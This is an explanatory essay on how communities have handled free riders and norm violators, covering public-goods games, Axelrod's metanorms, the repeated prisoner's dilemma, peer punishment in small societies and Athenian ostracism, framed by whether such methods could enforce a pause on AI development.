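# How communities have contained free riders and norm violators, and how far their methods can govern transformative technology

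## Free riding, norm violation and the cost of enforcement

A free rider enjoys a shared benefit without helping to provide it, like a passenger who skips the fare on a subway that other people's fares and taxes keep running. Any group that produces something in common, whether a drained field, a safe trade route or a limit on weapons, has to deal with free riders and with members who break the rules the arrangement depends on. Over the centuries, villages, merchant networks, professions and alliances of states have fined, shunned, expelled and bought off such people, and sometimes taken them back. Economists and philosophers study this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all did their part, but each has some reason not to.

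The same difficulty has come up with artificial intelligence. In March 2023 thousands of researchers and executives signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* (2023), pointed out that a company that ignored the request could pull ahead of its rivals and still share in the benefits of the safer research that their pause made possible. Nobody had the means to enforce the pause. Whether the older methods could provide enforcement, for AI or any other technology that could do global harm, depends on how they work and how much of a burden they place on the people who use them.

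According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, three conditions tend to produce free riding: what each member gets depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member gives up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on anyone else's. A member can then reason that if the others produce the good, it will be there anyway, and if they don't, one more contribution won't be enough. When everyone reasons this way, the good is never produced, so strictly speaking nobody has ridden free. David Hume observed around 1740 that group size matters. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows that backing out would wreck the project, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Mancur Olson built on that observation in *The Logic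 of Collective Action* (1965), the first book-length study of the problem.

### Violators, and people who only look like them

A norm is a rule, written or not, that the members of a group expect one another to follow. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave a stricter definition in *The Rules We Live By* (2006). A rule is a social norm in a population when enough people know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it, provided they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it. Some also need to believe that the others may reward or punish them. Because the preference is conditional, an open violation can do more damage than the act itself, by giving everyone who sees it a reason to doubt that others still follow the rule.

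A norm violator is anyone who breaks such a rule. Many norm violators are free riders, but a man who refused a duel when British society still expected gentlemen to fight violated a norm without taking anything from anyone. Defection is narrower and means choosing private gain over the action that the group has agreed on or relies on, as a fare dodger does, or a state that cheats on a treaty it has signed. A sanction is any disadvantage that others impose because of a violation, from gossip and open censure to fines and ostracism. In absorption, the group ends a defection without punishment by compensating, pardoning, paying or readmitting the defector.

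People can break a rule without defecting, either on principle or by mistake. Athens condemned Socrates for what he taught, and he submitted to execution. A principled dissenter like him breaks the rule openly and accepts the punishment, whereas the usual moral complaint against free riders is that they claim a privilege they rely on others not claiming. As for mistakes, in societies where a killing obliges the victim's kin to take revenge, the obligation usually lapses if the death proves to have been an accident. A penalty for accidents may make people more careful, but it cannot deter a deliberate choice, because an accident does not involve one.

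The outsider who never agreed is a harder case. Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public-address system, use it to entertain the whole street, and then demand that each resident take a turn as disc jockey. In his view, a resident who refuses does nothing unfair, because the others forced the benefit on the street. His critics answer with the example of a village threatened by tigers, where everyone must gather wood for a fence. The fence protects all or none, it is worth far more to each villager than the effort of gathering wood, and the villagers have no way to let anyone decline its protection, so a villager who stays at home does seem to be free riding. Even if so, it doesn't follow that the others may force that villager to help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, coercion needs a further argument, roughly that the good is important enough and that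 the group could not reasonably expect to produce it otherwise. A group of states or companies needs the same kind of argument if it wants to bind one that never signed.

### Four players with twenty tokens each

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used a public-goods game in which four players each hold 20 tokens. Each player decides how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common pool. Every token in the pool pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whoever contributed it. A contributed token therefore creates 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to its owner, a loss of 0.6. Each player earns the most by free riding, which here means keeping all 20 tokens, whatever the other three do.

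If all four players contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and each player receives 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps their original 20. A lone free rider keeps 20 and receives 24 from a pool of 60, for a total of 44, while the three contributors get 24 each. Compared with full cooperation, the free rider gains 12 tokens and each contributor loses 8.

Now suppose the players can see who gave what and can spend tokens to punish, with each token spent removing three from its target. Four tokens cancel the free rider's gain of 12, and a fifth would make cheating a loss. A contributor who spends all four alone drops from 24 to 20, which is what that player would have had if no one had ever cooperated. In a single round, the punisher gets nothing back. If a second round follows and the free rider now contributes, each of the other three earns 8 more than if the free rider had cheated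 again. Over the two rounds, the punisher gains 4 and the two bystanders gain 8 each, so punishing can be worthwhile, but a player does better when someone else does it.

A player who contributes faithfully but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free rider. Penalties of this kind swap one free rider problem for another, usually a more tolerable one, and they use up resources in the process. Here the four players' combined holdings fall from 116 to 100 once the four tokens and the twelve are gone, so the punishment makes sense only if it changes what people do later. (Many experimental subjects pay for it even when they have nothing to gain.)

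| Outcome | Would-be free rider | Other three players | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute | 32 | 32 each | 128 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 each | 80 |
| One free rider, no punishment | 44 | 24 each | 116 |
| One free rider, one contributor spends 4 tokens | 32 | 20, 24 and 24 | 100 |
| The three pay 12 tokens for the fourth's full contribution | 44 | 28 each | 128 |

The last row shows absorption in its crudest form. The three contributors each give the fourth player 4 tokens, and the fourth player contributes in full. Everyone does at least as well as under unpunished cheating, and no tokens are destroyed. The arrangement runs into trouble in the next round because all four players have noticed that holding out earns a player 12 tokens.

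### Punishing those who do not punish

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed solving second-order free riding with a "metanorm", a norm that members must also punish anyone who sees a violation and lets it pass. He tested it in a computer simulation with 20 agents. An agent that defected gained 3 points, and each of the others lost 1. Any agent that saw the defection could punish it, which reduced the defector's score by 9 points and the punisher's by 2. Each agent inherited a level of boldness, which governed how readily it defected, and a level of vengefulness, which governed how readily it punished. High scorers left more copies of themselves in the next generation. Axelrod concluded that with ordinary punishment alone the norm would tend to collapse, since vengeful agents lost points by punishing while the rest benefited without doing so. When he let agents punish non-punishers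 on the same terms, the norm took hold in all five of his runs, each 100 generations long.

Those runs were too short to show the long-run outcome. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for a million generations, using computing power that Axelrod did not have. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as he had reported, but in the long run it usually collapsed. It collapses because, once it succeeds, agents rarely defect and do so only when witnesses are unlikely. An agent that overlooks a defection is then also unlikely to be seen, so forgiving agents avoid the loss that comes with punishing others without being penalized for it. Vengefulness therefore declines, and boldness returns.

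Axelrod's result also depended on very heavy second-order penalties. An agent could gain 3 points from defecting in a round and lose as many as 3,078 for failing to punish. The norm collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo cut to a tenth both the penalty for not punishing and the points an enforcer lost by imposing it. They thought the smaller values more realistic, because people grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting but seldom at the colleagues who didn't complain. Raising the temptation to defect from 3 to 10 instead made the norm hold in almost every run, because more frequent violations gave enforcers more chances to catch one another failing to punish. If people behave similarly, enforcement may decay unnoticed when hardly anyone breaks a rule.

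The replications do not all agree. *The evolution of metanorms* reported results that generally supported Axelrod, but not his suggestion that an agent's readiness to punish defectors must be linked to its readiness to punish non-punishers. Galan and Izquierdo thought the norm could hardly last without that link, because agents could then obey the rule and avoid the burden of enforcing it. Simulations of twenty copying agents are weak evidence about villages or states, but they are good evidence that a second tier of punishment is not enough by itself, since someone has to bear the burden of that tier too.

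### When retaliation is enough

Cooperation can sometimes survive without special punishment if the same parties keep meeting. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In this example, each player gets R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the cooperator gets the worst payoff, 0. In a single meeting, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

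Suppose instead that the game repeats without a known end, and that a player values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. This discount factor lies between 0 and 1, and it can also take in the chance that the next round never comes. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects for ever. Steady cooperation is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which sums to R/(1 − δ). A defection brings T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well as cheating when

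δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 30 points from cooperating and 14 from cheating, and so has no reason to cheat. At 0.2, cooperating yields 3.75 points and cheating yields 5.25, so cheating is the better choice. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that cooperation in the laboratory needs stricter conditions than this threshold.

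The formula holds only if the parties will meet again often enough for future dealings to matter. A trader who passes through town once has a discount factor of zero there. The victim must also see the cheating at once. If a defector can collect T for k rounds before anyone notices, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 when discovery takes two rounds and to about 0.87 when it takes five. This is why so much of the effort in real agreements goes into inspection. Finally, the defector must survive to be punished and must care about the punishment. Retaliation affects only the defector's future, so it deters less as the gain from a single defection grows (with T at 101 the threshold is 0.98), and it does not deter at all where one act does irreversible harm.

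Retaliation also hurts the retaliator. Each of the two players forgoes 2 points in every round of the feud, so the victim has a reason to forgive, and a cheat who foresees this has a reason to try cheating. In larger groups, retaliation also can't be directed at the free rider alone. If the three contributors in the token game respond to a free rider by keeping their own tokens, the free rider falls from 44 to 20, but each contributor also falls from 24 to 20. A newcomer watching them could not tell the retaliators from the original cheat.

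### Hardin's forecast of ruin

In "The Tragedy of the Commons", published in *Science* in December 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." A herdsman who adds an animal to a pasture open to everyone keeps the whole gain but shares the damage to the grass with the other herdsmen. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin did not expect conscience to prevent this, because those who restrained themselves would lose out to those who did not. His remedies were private property and coercion by the state.

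Boyd and Richerson, in *Tragedy revisited* (2018), called Hardin's argument "clear and powerful, but wrong". Village-scale societies have organised hundreds of people for irrigation and war without police or courts, through shared moral norms and by punishing those who broke them, and Elinor Ostrom documented communities that managed their own common resources. Where violators are reliably punished, following the norm is in a person's own interest, and selfish people no longer have the advantage that Hardin described. This reply to Hardin holds only where somebody is willing to punish violators. Boyd and Richerson also limit it by scale. They regard problems that spill across many societies with few shared norms or institutions as the most difficult, and they doubt that there is another century to build new norms for some of these problems.

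So Hardin was wrong about what groups can do, but he may still be right about some of the largest problems. Whether he is right in a given case depends on five things. The first is who detects violations. Herdsmen can count a neighbour's cattle, but farmers who share an aquifer can hardly see how much water one well takes. The second is who punishes. An appointed enforcer relieves the members of the task, but someone must pay the enforcer, and members can avoid contributing to that too. The third is how great the burden of punishing is, and whether it falls on one person or many. The fourth is what the violator loses. A market can exclude a cheat, but nobody can exclude one from clean air or a stable climate. The fifth is what happens afterwards. The violator may accept the punishment and return, leave for good, retaliate, or find that the others have quietly stopped keeping the rule.

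## Peer punishment in laboratories and small societies

Peer punishment means sanctions that ordinary members impose at some sacrifice to themselves, without an appointed enforcer. In theory, it should be very rare because members can leave the punishing to others, which is known as second-order free riding. Yet players in laboratory experiments pay to punish quite readily. Anthropologists who have lived in societies without police or courts report more mixed evidence, and they disagree about how common peer punishment is.

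### Players who pay to punish

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), had groups of four play a game much like the twenty-token one, for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Without punishment, contributions gradually fell, and by the last round about half the players in stable groups kept all their tokens. When the same players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, contributions rose, and in the last round more than four in five contributed everything.

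A player in a stable group may punish a free rider out of self-interest, expecting him to contribute more to their shared pool in later rounds. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter removed that motive by regrouping 240 students after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Any improvement in a free rider's behaviour could then benefit only strangers. Punishers spent their own tokens, and each token took three from the target. Even so, 84% of the students punished somebody at least once in six rounds, and about three-quarters of the punishments were imposed by above-average contributors on below-average ones.

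Third-party punishment is punishment by people whom the violation did not harm. In experiments, players who only watched one person exploit another have paid to punish the exploiter. The philosopher of science Francesco Guala pointed out in *Reciprocity* (2012) that such punishment does not always raise the average level of cooperation.

Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), tested whether people would choose to live under such sanctions. Before each of 30 rounds, 84 participants chose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group whose members could do neither. Only about a third began in the group with sanctions. By the end, nearly everyone had joined it and was contributing almost everything, while contributions in the other group had fallen to nothing. Participants could see what people earned in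 both groups, so they had a selfish reason to move. Many free riders began to contribute as soon as they moved.

### Revenge, and punishment of the wrong people

Players can also punish those who contribute. When Herrmann and colleagues ran the twenty-token game in 16 cities, some players spent tokens to punish people who had given as much as they had, or more. The researchers called this antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and common in Athens and Muscat, and it greatly affected contributions. With punishment available, players in Boston gave about 18 of their 20 tokens on average, while players in Athens gave fewer than 6. Antisocial punishment was more common where the public disapproved less of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Some of it looked like revenge, since players who had just been punished tended to punish high contributors in the next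 round, presumably guessing who had punished them.

They had to guess because most experimenters hide the punisher's identity, which makes a feud almost impossible. A few experimenters have let targets retaliate. Guala reports that in those experiments players avenged about a quarter of the sanctions, the gain in cooperation vanished, and total earnings were among the lowest recorded in a public-goods game. Players who can see a feud coming tend to avoid whatever might start it. In one experiment with repeated dealings, they preferred to stop cooperating with a cheat rather than pay to punish the cheat.

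In a commentary published with Guala's article, Anna Dreber and David Rand noted that nearly all evolutionary models of punishment share the same omission. They let cooperators punish defectors but don't let defectors punish cooperators. When modellers allow both, punishment promotes cooperation much less or not at all. In one model where players interact only with their neighbours, the only strategy stable against every rival is to defect and then punish cooperators.

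Even well-aimed punishment uses up resources, as it did in the token game, so a group can contribute more while earning less. A study that measures only contributions may therefore make punishment look better than it is. Guala's review of the experiments also found no significant rise in cooperation once a punisher had to spend more than one token to remove three from the person punished.

Whether punishment leaves a group better off depends heavily on the setting. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues tested 360 versions of the game with about 7,100 people, varying 14 features together, including the game's length and whether players could talk. Punishment raised contributions fairly consistently, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. Whether players could communicate was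 the best single predictor of this effect, though most features mattered mainly in combination with others. Researchers who tested only one version could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether punishment benefits groups, depending on the version they chose.

### Guala's objection

Guala accepted that people in laboratories punish others at a loss to themselves, but he doubted that this behaviour holds groups together elsewhere. Fehr, Gächter and their allies explained the experiments by "strong reciprocity", a disposition to cooperate with cooperators and to punish defectors even when doing so never brings a gain. The rival idea, "weak reciprocity", covers strategies that benefit the people who use them in the long run, such as refusing to deal again with someone who cheated. An experiment can show that people are disposed to strong reciprocity without showing that any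 village depends on it.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as costly punishment. Let *b* be what each member gains when a free rider reforms, and *c* what the punisher spends. If *c* is greater than *b*, the punisher loses overall, and self-interest cannot explain the punishment. If *b* is greater than *c*, the punisher gains *b* − *c* but still falls behind the bystanders, who each gain *b*. In the two-round version of the token game, where *b* was 8 and *c* was 4, none of the three contributors would have fallen behind another if they had split the four tokens equally. Guala claims that real communities organize punishment so that both the overall loss and the relative loss are close to zero.

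His main example comes from Colin Turnbull's 1961 account of the Mbuti, forest hunters in the Congo. Mbuti families hunt together, with the men's nets forming a long arc while the women drive animals towards it. A man named Cephu secretly moved his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal to flee. On the way home the others mocked him, and at a camp meeting another headman quietly suggested that he leave if he thought himself too important for them. Cephu's few families could not hunt efficiently on their own. He apologised, and the others took all his meat, down to what was in his wife's cooking pot. Later one of them brought his family something to eat. The whole camp acted together, so nobody stood out as a target for revenge, and the others ate the meat instead of destroying it. (Cephu's clan did eventually leave for another band.)

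When the anthropologist Frank Marlowe asked the Hadza of Tanzania what they did about a lazy or stingy person in camp, they usually said they moved away from that person. Players in laboratory games don't have that option. Guala thinks they pay to punish because the experimenter gives them no other way to show displeasure and protects them from the consequences of punishing.

### The replies

Gächter answered that effective punishment should be hard to observe, because a credible threat seldom has to be carried out. He pointed to an experiment in which groups of three played for 50 rounds instead of the usual ten or fewer. Average contributions fell from 9.5 tokens to 3.7 without punishment, but averaged 17.6 in the second half of the game with it. Players used only 493 of their 5,100 opportunities to punish, and the rate fell from 14% in the first half to 5% in the second. In the group with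 the median level of cooperation, nobody punished anyone from round 19 onwards. Over the whole game, players earned more with punishment than without it, unlike in most short experiments.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it makes the field evidence harder to use. Guala complained that it sounded like "heads I win, tails you lose", because advocates who had described peer punishment as an established fact in small societies were now explaining why nobody should expect to see it. He also noticed that contributions dropped and punishment rose in the last round, which suggests that much of the earlier cooperation depended on the players expecting further rounds together.

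Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd, Sarah Mathew and Peter Richerson gave a different reply, that strong reciprocity had only ever required punishers to lose something, not to lose very much or to act alone. In a model that Boyd and Bowles had built with Herbert Gintis, group members first signal that they are willing to punish, then do so only if enough others have signalled too. The four also offered evidence that behaviour in the laboratory predicts behaviour outside it. Brazilian shrimpers cut holes in their traps to let young shrimp escape. Smaller holes increase a shrimper's catch today but reduce everyone's catch later. Shrimpers who gave more in a public-goods game cut larger holes. This is good evidence that the games measure a real willingness to cooperate, but it does not show who punishes the shrimpers who cut small holes.

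Others thought Guala had counted too few of the losses. Gabrielle Adams and Elizabeth Mullen cited whistle-blowers, who may lose their jobs for speaking up, and people who become less trusted after gossiping about others. The economist Marco Casari described a community in the Italian Alps where apparently two people had cut down 1,800 young grapevines in one night, the latest of several such attacks in five years. Guala asked whether the vine cutters were defending a common good or pursuing a private grudge, and nobody could tell him. His argument was weaker when he dismissed psychological burdens as irrelevant unless they reflect a material loss, because a person who dreads a confrontation will avoid it even if it would cost no money.

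By the end, the two sides were closer than their tone suggests, since both thought that serious punishment in small societies is usually collective. They still disagreed about whether punishers lose more than they gain, and as Guala said, no one had measured those losses and gains in the field well enough to settle the question.

Most people may not punish at all. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, asked 314 adults in Quebec how they would respond to small violations, such as a parent swearing at a daycare centre. They chose to do nothing 73% of the time, to complain to someone else 12%, to say something rude to the offender 10%, and to avoid the person in future 5%. After seeing other people respond mostly with one kind of punishment, they chose that kind more often, so people may also copy one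 another's inaction. The cases were hypothetical and 293 of the participants were women, so the percentages may not hold in real situations or for other groups.

### Three hundred conversations in the Kalahari

The anthropologist Polly Wiessner came closer than most researchers to counting punishment as it happened. She studied the Ju/'hoansi, a Kalahari people who traditionally lived by hunting and gathering. For eight weeks in 1974 and six weeks in 1996–97, she noted every topic that came up when three or more adults were talking. According to Peaceful Societies, an academic website that summarised her 2005 article, people criticised somebody's behaviour in 171 of the 308 conversations she recorded.

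Little of this criticism was about free riding. Just over half the critical conversations concerned behaviour that upset life in the camp: acting like a big shot and making trouble (12% each), keeping to oneself (11%), and drunkenness and sexual misconduct (9% each). People also complained about laziness, stinginess and greed, but they mostly ignored those who did not do their share. Men and women of every age and standing took part. Men were criticised much more often than women, partly because they acted like big shots more often and handled the contentious division of meat, and partly because criticising a woman might anger her husband. Camp leaders often stayed out of it to save their influence for mediation.

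Criticism usually started as a joke or a mocking imitation and grew harsher if the behaviour continued. It seldom produced any visible change. Most people who heard themselves criticised neither answered nor apologised, which gave others no quarrel to join. Some still took the complaint seriously and acted on it later. One man accused of being a big shot slaughtered a cow and shared the meat widely, on the pretext that the animal was dangerous. Another left the band for a few weeks after people stopped sharing meat with him. Criticism from a coalition was about twice as likely as criticism from an individual to make the offender conform, but the group was unanimous only 34% of the time. Somebody usually held back on purpose, because a person condemned by everyone might leave, and the group would lose their labour.

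Wiessner saw modest support for strong reciprocity in her records, because about 8% of the episodes ended badly for the punishers. Guala objected that these bad endings included broken friendships and the departure of a group member, which he did not count as the right kind of losses. Only 2 or 3% of the episodes led to violence, and he put the material loss to punishers at close to zero. His estimate seems right for the individual critic, but a quarrel that splits a camp can leave everyone poorer. Wiessner's records also leave out punishment that people carried out without talking, such as quietly withdrawing help. Punishment through talk was also fragile. By her account, alcohol and rapid social change had weakened it so much that the Ju/'hoansi could no longer control offenders, and homicides rose sharply between 1993 and 2003.

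### Raiders who desert

Gossip may be enough to correct a boastful neighbour, but it seems less likely to make people risk their lives. The Turkana, who herd livestock in East Africa and have no central authority, send out raiding parties of several hundred men, many of whom are neither relatives nor everyday companions. Each raider has good reason to go home or hang back while others fight. Mathew and Boyd, in *Punishment Sustains Large-Scale Cooperation in Prestate Warfare* (2011), collected accounts of raids and found that some men deserted or shirked, and that their communities punished them.

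Community members discuss whether the man has committed an offence. If they decide he has, men of his age group beat him, and he may also have to pay a fine. This is third-party punishment, because the people who suffered from his cowardice do not carry out the beating. It maintains cooperation on a scale that mockery in a camp of 25 people could hardly reach. Mathew and Boyd's case is the best field evidence that punishment without a state can sustain a dangerous collective effort.

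The Turkana study is weaker evidence that punishers make a sacrifice. Bowles and his co-authors, who included Mathew and Boyd, said that punishing takes time and effort and may damage valuable relationships. Guala replied that the version of the study he had seen did not analyze those burdens, and that collective judgment, group beatings and fines all keep them small. Violations are also easier to detect among the Turkana than in many groups, because a man's companions on a raid can see him run away.

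### Coalitions that kill

Killing is the most dangerous sanction, because the target will resist and the relatives may take revenge. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm looked for it in reports on 50 mobile foraging societies that he considered most like those of the late Ice Age. In his commentary on Guala, he reported that ethnographers had recorded capital punishment in 24 of them. Eleven of these societies had killed people for malicious sorcery, five for repeated murder and three for behaving like tyrants. Only one had killed for theft, and only one for cheating over meat. The people killed had usually frightened the group, and almost never merely failed to contribute.

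In a smaller sample of ten societies, Boehm found six where the group assigned the killing to a close male relative of the condemned man, who would ambush him. A relative could catch him asleep, and nobody would avenge a death within the family. This makes the killing much safer for the group, but the executioner loses a kinsman and runs a slight risk, while the others bear no loss or risk. The precaution does not always prevent revenge. Among the Aranda of central Australia, elders sometimes sent a party of young men to carry out a sentence, and in two recorded cases the dead man's relatives thought it unjust and killed the executioners.

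The primatologist Richard Wrangham has built a theory of human evolution, often called the execution hypothesis, on such killings. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (Garfield, Ringen and colleagues, 2023), which Wrangham co-wrote, sets out its steps. Once groups of men could conspire, they could kill a domineering man who was too strong for any one of them. Over many generations this removed the most hot-tempered men from the breeding population, so humans became tamer, much as domestic animals did. The men who formed these alliances could then punish anyone else in the group, and a reputation for following the rules became vital.

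The evidence that executions shaped human evolution is suggestive at best. Reports of executions in 24 of 50 societies show that the practice is widespread, but give very little indication of how often it happened. Boehm himself called executions rare, and they could drive evolution only if they happened at a steady rate and the people killed differed heritably from the survivors. His sample leans towards Inuit and Australian peoples, which may exaggerate the share of sorcery cases. However, executions may be undercounted, because colonial governments treated them as murder and people had reason to hide them. Modern foragers are an uncertain guide to what happened many thousands of years ago. Much of the killing in small societies also has nothing to do with enforcing cooperation. Jealous husbands account for a large share of it, and among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, fights over women often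 split the village.

### Why the surveys disagree

Larger surveys reduce the risk of picking a convenient example. In a 2023 study, Garfield and colleagues used ethnographic records from 131 mostly non-industrial societies to examine how people punished adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and violations of religious and food rules. Reputational punishment was more common in egalitarian societies and in those that did not store food. Material penalties such as fines were more common in societies that stored food, perhaps because people there had more worth taking. Physical punishment was moderately associated with dependence on hunting, and execution with social stratification. The link between execution and stratification fits slightly awkwardly with the execution hypothesis, which describes execution among equals, although a practice may begin among equals and become more common under chiefs.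 Closely related societies did not punish in especially similar ways, so these systems seem to change fairly quickly.

Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology* (2026), separated punishment by third parties from retaliation by victims, which the 2023 survey had not done. They studied 60 societies, each from a different region of the world, and estimated that third-party punishment was present in about 94% of them and direct retaliation by the victim in about 67%. They counted a practice as present only if at least two passages in a society's records showed it and two readers had confirmed each passage.

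| Kind of punishment | Share of the 60 societies |
|---|---|
| By third parties of any kind | 94% |
| By third parties acting for the community | 93% |
| By the victim | 67% |
| By the victim's relatives | 39% |
| By the victim's friends or allies | 9% |

These figures seem to refute Guala, and to conflict with Zachary Garfield's own fieldwork with a colleague among the Mentawai of Indonesia, which found no third-party punishment in 444 offences, though outsiders often mediated. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, however, third parties played an important role in village courts. Much of the conflict comes from the definitions. The 2026 study by Garfield and colleagues counted any action that left an offender worse off because of the offence, including ridicule, whether or not the punisher lost anything, while Guala was looking for cases where the punisher did. Both draw on Turnbull's work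 on the Mbuti, where Guala sees sanctions that left the punisher little worse off and the 2026 study sees third-party punishment, and both descriptions can be true.

The surveys also count as peer punishment many cases that involve appointed enforcers. Their samples include societies with courts, chiefs and police. In preliminary coding of 1,176 passages on punishment on the community's behalf, Garfield and colleagues classed 38% as institutional and 27% as informal, with the rest unclear or mixed. The informal share is large enough to show that people punish on one another's behalf without courts. But most of the punishment the researchers found was collective and had the community's approval, which they said fits poorly with the theory of strong reciprocity and its lone moralist. Punishment on the community's behalf was also more common in societies with specialised occupations and political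 offices, while retaliation by victims was less common there.

It is also unclear who counts as a third party. When a man avenges his murdered brother, the 2026 study classifies this as third-party punishment because the brother was the victim. Someone else might call it retaliation by the injured family, since a murder victim cannot retaliate. Cephu's case has the same difficulty. He reduced everyone's chance of catching an animal, so every hunter who mocked him was a victim. When a violation harms the whole group, there may be no third parties.

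The last difference is between rules and events. An early ethnographer wrote that the punishment for incest in the Ganda kingdom in East Africa was death, but we can't tell from this whether the Ganda executed one person or a hundred, or let most offenders off. Garfield and colleagues combined statements like this with accounts of actual cases. They also drew their passages from parts of the archive indexed under subjects such as offences, sanctions and the execution of justice, which are likely to cover formal punishment but not muttered complaints. Their 94% is therefore the share of societies with a record of the practice, not a measure of how often offenders there were punished. Wiessner's notes and the Mentawai cases come closer to measuring that, because the researchers started from conversations or offences and included those where nobody did anything.

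## Exclusion and costly membership

Exclusion means denying a violator the benefits of membership, trade or legal protection, as the Hadza do when they move away from a lazy neighbour. It is usually less of a burden on a group than other sanctions. Suppose the three contributors in the token game expel the free rider. They still fill a pool of 60 tokens and still receive 24 each, while the free rider falls from 44 to 20. If they expel a contributor instead, each remaining member loses 8 tokens a round. A group therefore loses little by excluding someone if it can do without that person and can keep outsiders away from the benefit.

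Whether it deters anyone is another matter. A member who cheats once collects 44 tokens and then lives outside the group on W tokens a round, while a faithful member gets 32 a round indefinitely. By the same reasoning as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of exclusion works when

δ ≥ (44 − 32)/(44 − W)

The threshold is 0.5 if an outsider can earn 20 tokens a round, and it rises to 0.75 if an outsider can earn 28. At 32, the threat of exclusion doesn't deter a member, however much the member cares about the future. A group can strengthen the threat by making life better inside the group or worse outside it.

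### Ten years away from Athens

In the fifth century BC, the citizens of Athens could exile one man a year without accusing him of anything. In the sixth of the ten periods of their political year, the assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism. If it agreed, the citizens voted about two months later on whom to exile.

The ancient historian Philochorus described that second vote in a fragment that John Paul Adams of California State University, Northridge has collected with other ancient accounts. Officials fenced off the market place and left ten entrances. Citizens went in by tribe and handed over pieces of broken pottery, face down, each with a man's name scratched on it. The man with the most votes had ten days to settle his affairs and then had to stay away for ten years, though he kept the income from his property. Kuokkanen points out in *Ostracism, Inner Change and the Dynamics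 of Reintegration in Classical Athens* that nobody brought charges or nominated candidates.

An Athenian ostracism required 6,000 votes, but ancient writers disagreed about which votes counted toward that number. Plutarch, in his *Life of Aristides*, took it to be the total number of votes cast, and most modern historians follow him. Philochorus seems to have meant 6,000 votes against one man, which would have been much harder to reach.

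The Athenians used the procedure rarely, and never against free riders in the ordinary sense. Kuokkanen puts the number of ostracisms at nine to fifteen between 488/7 BC and about 415 BC, with five in the 480s. According to the Aristotelian *Constitution of the Athenians*, the first three men expelled were friends of the tyrants who had ruled the city until 510, and after that the voters also removed others who seemed too powerful.

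*Exile, Ostracism, and Democracy* (Forsdyke, 2005) interprets ostracism as a limit on conflict within the elite. In earlier Greek cities such as Corinth and Megara, leading families fought for power and the winners drove out the losers. The exiles often found allies abroad, returned, and drove out the winners. When ordinary Athenians gained control of their city around 508 BC, they also took over decisions about exile. They used that power sparingly, expelling at most one man a year, by a lawful vote and for a fixed term. Some of these men later resumed distinguished careers. Each year the assembly first voted on whether to hold an ostracism, and even when it decided against one, the vote reminded ambitious men that the people could intervene.

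Her reading explains the mild terms well, since a man with an income and a date of return has less reason to come back with an army, but it explains the timing less well. Kuokkanen cites the historian L. G. H. Hall's objection that a vote available only once a year was an odd way to settle a sudden crisis. Barbato (2021), in *'For Themistocles of Phrearrhioi, on Account of Honour'*, adds that historians have weak evidence for some of the rivalries supposed to lie behind particular ostracisms.

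Barbato thinks the voters were enforcing norms about honour, which a man could break by claiming too much of it or by behaving shamefully. His title comes from a potsherd cast against Themistocles, the Athenian commander in the war with Persia. On other sherds, voters complained about the horses, love of money and new hairstyle of an aristocrat named Megacles. These comments are the closest thing to a record of what ordinary voters thought, but only a small percentage of the sherds carry one, so the motives of most voters remain uncertain.

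Węcowski (2022), in *Athenian Ostracism and its Original Purpose*, argues that the threat of ostracism mattered more than the expulsions. A politician who pushed for a vote to remove a rival might be expelled himself, so politicians had reason to restrain their quarrels. On this view, ostracism was rare because the threat worked. A review in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (2023) called this argument ingenious but did not accept that it showed why the Athenians had created the institution. Ostracism could also have been rare because people had little use for it, as with punishment in Gächter's quiet laboratory groups.

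The last man the Athenians ostracised was Hyperbolus, in about 416 BC. According to Plutarch, the voters were about to expel either Alcibiades or Nicias, the two most powerful men in the city, when the two combined their factions and turned the vote against Hyperbolus. The people felt that the pair had abused the institution, so they abandoned it. Plutarch was writing some five centuries later and reported this as something people said. Philochorus confirms that the practice ended with Hyperbolus, but does not blame a plot. If Plutarch's story is true, ostracism could not restrain two powerful rivals once they joined forces.

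### Outlaws in a country without police

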